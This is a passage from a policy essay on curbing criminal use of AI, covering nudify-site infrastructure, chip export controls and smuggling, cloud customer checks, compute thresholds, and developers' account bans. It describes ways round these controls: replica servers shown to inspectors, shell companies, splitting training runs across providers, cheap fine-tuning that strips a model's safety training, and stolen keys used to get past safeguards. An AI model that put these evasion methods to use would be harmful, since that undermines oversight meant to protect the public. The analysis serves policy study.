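Sign-in is the easiest of these services for an operator to do without, because the operator can replace it with a password form in an afternoon. Google provided sign-in on 53 of the 85 nudify sites in Indicator's review. In 2024, after WIRED magazine asked about nudify sites that used their sign-in systems, Discord and Apple closed the developer accounts behind some of them. The main benefit of withdrawing sign-in is that visitors no longer see a familiar logo on the login page and assume that a large company has approved the service.

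### App stores and disguised apps

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, so they have more control over their stores than a search engine has over the web. They have still let nudify apps through. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a clothed woman naked or nearly so. It put their downloads at more than 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. Many of the people who downloaded them surely wanted ordinary photo or video editing. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

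Some sellers get past app store reviewers by hiding what their apps can do. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) describes apps that appeared to offer pet portraits, language lessons or fitness features but could secretly switch on an explicit image generator. A reviewer who tests such an app before the switch sees only the harmless features. To catch these apps, the store would have to retest apps after approval, preferably by following the ads that bring customers to them.

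App stores have much more influence over companies that value their listing. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of women and children in large numbers, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove the app. xAI has one famous product and can't relaunch it disguised as something else. The seller of a disguised app can abandon the name and try again, so the store has to make each new developer account slower and costlier to obtain.

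### Bulletproof hosts and the 2025 sanctions

If ordinary hosting companies refuse an operator, it can turn to bulletproof hosting. These hosts ignore complaints or, as Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* explains, warn the customer early enough to move. Some help customers hide their identities. Others run on hacked machines and change addresses rapidly, which makes the network hard to shut down, though any one machine can disappear when its owner notices the hack.

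Even bulletproof hosts have rules. Krebs on Security (2019) quotes an advertisement by a seller known as Yalishanda, who accepted spyware and software for stealing bank details but banned pornography, most phishing and outgoing email spam. Yalishanda probably banned spam because mass email quickly puts a host's addresses on blocklists, which hurts every other customer. Some of these hosts might therefore refuse a deepfake site too.

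A bulletproof host also depends on suppliers, since it has to lease internet addresses, rent space in data centres and connect to larger networks. In November 2008, two of those networks disconnected McColo, a Californian host that controlled much of the world's spam, and global spam fell by roughly two thirds overnight. Few actions against hosting have had such a large effect, but spam returned to its former level in about four months.

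Governments tried sanctions against hosting companies in 2025. Sanctions freeze any of the target's assets within reach and forbid companies in the sanctioning country to deal with it. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Dutch police took 127 of the host's servers offline the next day. The US sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July. In November the three countries sanctioned Media Land and identified its head, Alexander Volosovik, as the person behind the alias Yalishanda.

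According to the US Treasury, the hosting company Aeza responded to sanctions by rebranding and moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. Its customers therefore didn't need to find a new host. The US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore too in November. The move took some effort and left Aeza dependent on a company within reach of British law, but it doesn't show that the customers stopped offending. A better test of whether sanctions work would be to count the malicious sites on a host's addresses beforehand, then look for the same sites elsewhere a few months later.

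These cases all concern ransomware, spam and stolen data, so they apply only indirectly to AI services. Most of the deepfake sites that Morgan and colleagues studied had little need for a bulletproof host while Cloudflare would serve them. If the mainstream companies withdrew, some sites would pay more for less reliable service, and those that earned very little might close.

### Over-blocking and the case for neutral infrastructure

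Companies deeper in the network can act less precisely. A host can delete one picture, but a registrar can only switch off the whole domain. In February 2011 US authorities pursuing child abuse images seized mooo.com, a domain that about 84,000 sites shared. Visitors to all of them saw a notice about child pornography until the authorities reversed the seizure. Suspending a hacked website's domain similarly punishes an innocent owner, when the host could remove the illegal page and help repair the flaw.

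Content-delivery networks face the same problem. In June 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a woman's claim against Cloudflare over intimate pictures of her that her former fiancé had posted on Facebook, which used Cloudflare's network. The court applied Section 230, the American law that shields internet services from most liability for what other people publish. It is unclear whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty covers such networks. Goldman, in *Cloudflare Defeats Lawsuit Over Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) on Facebook*, asks what would happen if it did. Cloudflare can't remove a single item, so it might have to block all of Facebook after each complaint.

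Defenders of neutral infrastructure also worry about who decides which sites lose service. Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that the decision was arbitrary and that nobody should have such power. The company later said that authoritarian governments had cited this decision, and its 2019 decision to drop the forum 8chan, when demanding that it abandon human-rights groups. The sanction also relies on people breaking the law, because losing Cloudflare's protection hurts a site mainly when somebody attacks it.

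These are good reasons not to make Cloudflare judge every page that crosses its network, but they are weaker for sites that exist to break the law. Cloudflare already ends service to sites dedicated to child abuse material, and its transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving such material, according to Novaknown. The same report lists no voluntary terminations of domains. Cloudflare can evidently identify dedicated sites and act against them, at least when the law is clear and trusted organisations supply the reports.

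Morgan and colleagues' figures suggest treating dedicated sites differently from mixed ones. Dropping the 38 dedicated sites would remove little that anyone has a right to publish. The other 50 also carry other material, so complaints should go first to the operator or host, who can remove individual pictures. An independent body could verify that a site is dedicated to abuse, publish its criteria and hear appeals quickly. Speed matters because mistakes can last. US authorities seized the domain of the music blog Dajaz1 in 2010 over alleged copyright infringement and returned it a year later without bringing a case. The hardest decisions would concern a mixed site that ignores every valid complaint. A court is better placed than Cloudflare to decide when such a site has lost the protection that its lawful pages would otherwise give it.

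## Controlling chips and cloud computing

Taking a deepfake site offline doesn't delete the image generator behind it, which may be saved on thousands of home computers. But that model first had to be trained, and training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Governments have tried to exploit this scarcity by restricting who can buy the chips, checking where they end up, and asking cloud companies to identify customers who rent them.

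### Why chips look like a chokepoint

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the first full case for compute governance, or regulating AI through the computing power it needs. They contrasted compute with datasets, algorithms and model weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost after downloading them. A chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user.

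The data centres that hold the largest clusters are hard to hide, and there are few of them. About 140 in the world had a capacity above roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. Regulators can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. Very few firms can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. Controls could leave almost all other computing alone, since high-end AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

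Chips do very well by the criteria used to single out banks in the spam trade. ASML's chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas a spammer could replace a bank account within weeks. But a chip maker can't shut off a chip it has already sold, as a bank can close an account at any time, and the chip may run for years in the buyer's building. Controls therefore have to work at the moment of sale, unless the chip can report its location or the user rents it from a company that can switch it off.

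The chip supply is still concentrated in 2026, though Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that export restrictions would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would gradually weaken the chokepoint.

### Export controls and smuggling

The main American control is the export licence. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to China, or to a firm headquartered there, must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The application names the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

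Chips rarely go straight from Nvidia to the user. A server maker builds them into machines, and a reseller may then supply a data centre in a third country. If the reseller lies about the destination, the paperwork looks correct while the servers go on to China. To catch this, officials can visit the data centre to see whether the equipment is there, which is called an end-use check.

US rules on chip exports have changed often. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted every country into three tiers for chip exports. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it, but had not formally withdrawn it more than a year later. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on some advanced chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.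 Two months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), the Commerce Department dropped a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. The older licence requirements for China remain in force.

BIS keeps a list of organisations that cannot buy controlled goods without a licence. When the restrictions cover only the organisations named on the list, an exporter can check a subsidiary's name against it, find nothing and go ahead with the sale. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have made front companies less useful. It suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China, and moved the start date to 10 November 2026.

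Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips were in one place and each ran at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about three weeks. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, and a training run needs thousands of them joined by fast connections. Smuggling therefore probably helps Chinese developers considerably without giving any one of them a leading cluster.

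Prosecutors have become more active. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 1,040 chips, less than 1% of the median estimate for 2024.

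A US indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 suggests how smugglers might defeat an end-use check. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. The executive allegedly used his own companies to hide who had placed the orders. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the conspirators allegedly showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China. If that is true, inspectors who only count servers also need to switch them on to check that they are real.

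Regulators can collect large penalties from offenders that have assets. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chip-making machinery. Miller & Chevalier note that this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. For a seller with a 20% profit margin, the expected penalty exceeds the profit once the chance of paying it is above 10%. Such a penalty is much less of a deterrent to a front company whose owner can empty its accounts before the money is collected. More investigators would help against both kinds of offender, and BIS has asked for an extra $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

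Even perfect export controls would affect only certain buyers. They can hold back a rogue developer in China who wants to train a leading model, but a fraudster in London can buy or rent the same chips legally.

### Using timing signals to locate a chip

If a chip could prove where it was, exporters would depend less on resellers' promises. An owner can easily fake a location report or an internet address, so the more promising method measures delay. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

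maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds must be within about 300 km of it. If a chip licensed for use in Singapore were moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, it would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. In practice it would take longer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer than it is.

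The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a version of location verification in which the chip contacts a dozen or more servers in different places. Each reply time shows the farthest the chip could be from that server, which gives a circle around the server. The chip must be where the circles overlap.

Slow replies are harder to interpret. A 20-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, and the delay may be due to a busy network. Even a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi doesn't show which country the chip is in, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from China. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the exporter learns that something may be wrong but not where the chip went.

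The secret key is another weak point. A smuggler who copied it could leave a small device in Singapore to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location methods are untested at scale, and that those relying on the chip's own report or the network's layout are easy to fool. The Foundation for American Innovation says delay-based checks are hard to fool. These claims are mostly about different methods, and both are plausible. Delay measurements look good enough to find a stolen shipment that nobody has tampered with, but no one has yet shown that they can withstand a well-funded state.

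### What the Chip Security Act would require

A bill in the US Congress would require some form of checking. As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026, a week after a Super Micro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

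*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it should not. The mechanism could be a timing check or a periodic audit at the customer's site. An earlier House draft also allowed an American company to certify that it still controlled all its chips. A separate rule, also due within a year, would require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be or when there is evidence of tampering.

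Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest customer could prepare for them. The alleged replica servers make this a serious weakness. The duty would also apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad after the rule takes effect, so it would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

The industry's ability to comply is less doubtful than its public position suggests. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a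 request for confirmation. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The package would also stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of passing, but they were not yet law in early December. If they pass that month, the first compulsory checks could be as late as December 2027.

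### Checking who rents the chips

A developer who can't buy chips can often rent them. US export rules may require a licence when a supplier knows its chips or technical support will help a cloud company train models for a customer based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. But National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in 2025 that, without the Diffusion Rule, no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing itself.

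The Commerce Department had proposed to fill part of this gap with know-your-customer checks. Its draft rule of January 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes the required "Customer Identification Program", which resembles the checks that banks make. Companies would have had to collect details including a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the real owners of a corporate customer.

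A second duty would have required providers to report when they knew that a transaction with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that deliberately ignoring the signs would have counted as knowledge. The rule would not have covered American customers, so a domestic criminal would not have triggered a report.

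The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025, and AGORA's archive lists the Department of Commerce text as a proposed rule. There is therefore no record of how well it would have worked, though there are reasons to expect certain ways around it.

The simplest way to evade customer checks is to use a shell company. A Chinese developer could register a firm in Malaysia, appoint a local director and open a bank account there. The firm's documents would all be genuine, so checking them would not reveal who was paying. The nudify company with registrations in England and Belize shows how cheaply even a small business can arrange this. A provider is more likely to identify the real customer if it asks where the money comes from and why a new firm with three employees needs thousands of chips.

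Splitting the work among providers is another way to evade the rule. Developers regularly save the state of a model during training, and they can move the saved file to another provider and continue there. Someone could divide a run of 10^26 operations into ten stages of 10^25, each with a different cloud company under a different name, so that no provider would see more than a tenth of the run. Yet finishing one stage in 30 days would still take about 9,600 chips, at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. A customer of that size is conspicuous if the rule covers the number of connected chips rented as well as the total number of operations.

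The revoked executive order separately targeted clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at peak speed. The 9,600-chip customer would have been below a tenth of that threshold. A lower threshold would catch each stage, and a shared register of large customers would let a regulator connect them. Neither measure would cover a foreign cloud company that bought its own chips and had no American parent or supplier agreement.

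### How little compute it takes to alter a model

Everything so far concerns the largest training runs. A common approximation gives the compute that a run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, usually words or parts of words. For each token, the model makes a prediction using one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

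Suppose somebody downloads a model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 100 million tokens of text in which an assistant obeys harmful requests. This would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8), or 4.8 × 10^18, operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, about two million times as many. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish the job in 12,000 seconds, or three hours and 20 minutes. At $5.60 an hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used for renting an H100 chip, the job would cost about $19.

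The table compares this job with larger ones at the same chip speed.

| Training run | Operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold | Equipment and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^18 | About 1 in 2 million | 1 chip for 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Fine-tune 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | About 1 in 24,000 | 8 chips for a day and a half |
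| Train 8 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | About 1 in 14 | 700 chips for 30 days |
| Reach the EU threshold | 10^25 | All of it | 9,600 chips for 30 days |
| Reach California's threshold | 10^26 | Ten times as much | 96,000 chips for 30 days |

In an experiment that fits the first row, cited by Sastry and colleagues, researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. The altered model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. No chip licence or cloud threshold could have distinguished that job from the many harmless ones of the same size. Lowering the threshold two-million-fold would require reports from students and small businesses all over the world, and someone with a gaming computer at home would still not report.

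Specialised models create a similar problem. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. The revoked executive order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. This approach works only if officials know in advance which small models are dangerous, and it relies on developers to report what data they use.

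Compute controls therefore reach a rogue developer who wants to build a frontier model from scratch, because that requires a large and visible supply of chips for months. They miss the far more common rogue developer who alters someone else's model, and they miss nearly all criminal users. They also become less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability and open-weight models spare their users the cost of training altogether. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so controls can still be used to monitor new dangers. But that depends on large training runs remaining difficult to spread over many small sites.

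### Running a model for many users

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. A cloud company might notice how much an offshore deployer with millions of customers uses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance could at least reveal who has the most inference capacity.

The most popular nudify site on ISD's map had just over 9 million monthly visitors. If each visitor made three images and each image took five seconds on one chip, the site would need 135 million seconds of chip time a month, or about 52 chips running constantly. Any small cloud company could supply that, and much of the work could run on gaming hardware. A provider that examined the site would learn what the chips were doing, but the number of chips alone would not attract attention.

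Large teams of AI agents are easier to notice. A criminal group might run 10,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second with a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the agents would need 5 × 10^16 operations per second. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training models. If each chip runs at a quarter of the earlier speed, or 10^14 operations per second, the group would need 500 chips. At $5.60 per chip per hour, they would cost about $2 million a month. A cloud company should know who is behind a bill of that size, unless the group spreads the work over stolen accounts.

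A group running AI agents could rent ten chips from each of 50 providers with no loss of speed, because the agents can work separately. Splitting a training run this way is far harder. Controls on inference would therefore be useful mainly against big, careless operations and those that need one reliable supplier. Cloud companies would do better to act on evidence of what a customer is doing, such as a police report or a victim's complaint, than on how much compute the customer uses.

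### Privacy, security and competitiveness

Monitoring computation can expose sensitive information about people and companies. A cloud provider's records might reveal that a hospital is analysing patient data or that a start-up is about to launch a product, and a central register would attract spies. Because of these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing from the controls. They point out that providers already know how many chip-hours a customer buys, which type of chip the customer uses and how the chips are connected. A regulator can use those facts to identify a frontier training run without reading any of the customer's data.

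That answer is convincing for very large customers. At the chip speed and price that Sastry and colleagues used, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, and a company spending that much can reasonably be expected to identify itself. But the draft cloud rule would have applied identity checks to all foreign customers, including someone renting a server for a blog. Limiting the checks to large purchases of AI computing would have protected more privacy and given up little security, since the small customers who pose a risk are the hardest to pick out anyway.

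Another worry about location checks is that a feature built to report on a chip could become a way to attack it. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. It does not ban such mechanisms. Congress could settle the point by adding a prohibition.

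Commercial objections are harder to judge. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues for keeping the chip provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Foreign customers who dislike American tracking might buy from Huawei instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials who can verify a chip's location can safely approve more exports. This argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia, where the concern is that chips will be sent on to China, than for China itself, where the concern is the buyer. Nvidia loses revenue from a ban on sales to China even if its chips can report their location.

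The burden on ordinary firms will also depend on how many of them the thresholds cover as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover hundreds later, so Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. Raising a threshold would spare those companies, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that first justified the control.

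## Controlling access to models, and the limits set by open weights

Controls on chips miss nearly all criminal users. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can cut these users off by closing their accounts, but it cannot stop anyone from running a copy of the weights on their own computer.

### How a developer finds and removes a criminal customer

Screening can begin when a customer opens an account. A developer can check whether the customer's internet address and payment details come from a country it serves. But a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Amsterdam. Proof of identity is harder to fake, but asking everyone for it would put off many honest customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes asking only some customers. Anthropic can demand identification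 if an account shows signs of resale, or of use from a country where the company offers no service, such as China, Russia or Iran, and can ban customers who don't provide it.

Once the customer starts using the model, programs called classifiers scan for forbidden requests. A classifier can block a request immediately or refer the account to an investigator. Developers need investigators because criminals are a tiny share of their customers. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to criminals, and its classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people, so automatic bans would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

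Investigators then look for other accounts that share the offender's infrastructure or habits, and ban the whole group. They may also send internet addresses, domain names and other identifying details to rival developers and the police. Sharing these details helps because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, an operation may use different companies' models for different jobs, and each company sees only the part that involves its own models.

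Much of what developers do to control access to their models is company policy. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. The code of practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive measures against it, but is voluntary.

### Criminals in the 2026 threat reports

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of them.

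| Who | What they used Claude for | Reported scale | How they got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Finding leaked credentials, breaking in and copying data | One theft reached about 200 customers of a single software company | Their own accounts, and keys stolen from victims |
| A dating-app studio in China | Chatting as fake people | More than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Resellers |
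| A French-speaking hacktivist | Attacking European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, some showing political opinions | Stolen keys |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacking booking sites, then AI companies | About 30 AI companies in four days | Their own access, then victims' keys |
| A consultant in Mali | Writing surveillance software for the state intelligence service | Three mobile networks with about 25 million SIM cards | A subscription |

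The dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each user. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because it included neither the charges nor the lie that the personas were human. A classifier that judges conversations one at a time would have had little to flag.

The other developers describe similar crimes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through an automated chatbot. In May, Google reported that it had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google thinks it may have found the exploit early enough to prevent large-scale use. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) names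 the profit-seeking group TeamPCP among those using AI to do more with few resources. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who increasingly deploy teams of AI agents.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) includes the largest set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the users, 560, had sought help with malware. Only 54 had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, but these tended to be the most dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein scored each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

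### The Russian and Iranian accounts

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents that they presented as leaks and to help write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

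OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines". The campaign's operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about 15 months before the announcement. Both groups used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

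The bans took away a writing assistant, but the operators could have done much of the work without it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly wrote reports for their superiors. The local researchers had produced much of the centre's published material themselves. The bans probably helped more by exposing the campaigns, because editors who know a journalist is fictitious can remove their articles and refuse new ones.

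### What a count of bans leaves out

Like the fisheries inspectors, developers can count only the offenders they catch, so a rise in bans may reflect more crime or better detection. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. They also analysed only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because they had enough detail, and Claude itself graded the users' technical skill.

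Data from outside the AI companies can help a little. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) examined reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after it. This method can detect a change in the trend, but it can't rule out other causes or show which models criminals used.

The reports also seldom describe what offenders do after a ban, and Anthropic's few examples are discouraging. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Some of the virologists were doing research that could make viruses more dangerous. The operator was back within days and also began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

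Anthropic reports no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying. Its safeguards may be part of the reason, since users at the Chinese AI company Zhipu reportedly gave up on Fable's cyber abilities and switched to an older Claude model and a model from an American rival. But few people have access to Mythos, and Anthropic can only report misuse it detects.

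### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

Companies that build on a hosted model connect to it with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer. Anthropic describes a criminal market in these keys. Thieves find them in carelessly published software or on hacked computers, and brokers pass them to resellers who offer cheap access. The buyer's requests appear to come from the key's rightful owner, who also pays for them. One group of resellers promised buyers discounted Claude, but supplied a different model and stole the buyers' own account details.

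When a reseller sells access through stolen keys, banning the user is difficult because the account belongs to an innocent company. The developer has to cancel the key and give the customer a new one, while the reseller moves on to the next stolen key. Acting against the reseller may therefore accomplish more.

Microsoft acted against a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI services, disabled some safeguards and resold the access. Buyers made thousands of abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who supplied them to others, and users.

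In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website central to the operation, which disrupted the service and gave investigators more evidence. Members of the operation began to speculate about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two members in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

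The lawsuit shows that a large company can unmask anonymous resellers within a few months, without waiting for the police. Collecting damages is harder, especially from someone in Iran. The case also did not end the trade, since Anthropic was still describing a thriving market in stolen keys a year and a half later. Criminals will keep finding keys as long as customers leave them exposed, so developers should also scan public software for their own keys and cap the spending on each key.

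### Reserving risky abilities for vetted customers

Some requests look the same whoever makes them. A security engineer and an attacker may both ask how to get past a firewall, and research on a toxin can lead to a painkiller or a weapon. A model that treats all users alike will either refuse the engineer or help the attacker.

Vetted access is a way around this. The developer blocks the risky ability for ordinary customers and restores it for those who prove who they are and why they need it. Anthropic does this for security work through its Cyber Verification Program. It now argues that the most advanced biology capabilities should be available only through such schemes, because a classifier can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions. In 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

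Vetting creates new targets for attackers. The Russian-speaking extortionist in the table tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on companies that work with AI developers, but none worked. A vetting scheme also has to decide whom to trust, and a famous university will qualify more easily than an independent researcher or a small hospital in a poor country.

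Rival suppliers are a bigger weakness, because the virology platform's operator could send requests that Claude refused to another company's model. Claude's restrictions therefore protected the public only to the extent that other available models were less capable or equally strict. If anyone can download a capable alternative, no vetting scheme can keep its capabilities from people the scheme has rejected.

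### Why nobody can recall a published model

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer knows who is using them or for what. Taking the weights down doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded. In August 2024, the AI company Runway removed the popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other users had copies and put them back online. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards with further training.

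The surveillance platform in Mali shows how local models limit enforcement. The consultant used Claude to write the software, but the finished system uses local models on the agency's own computers. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the platform.

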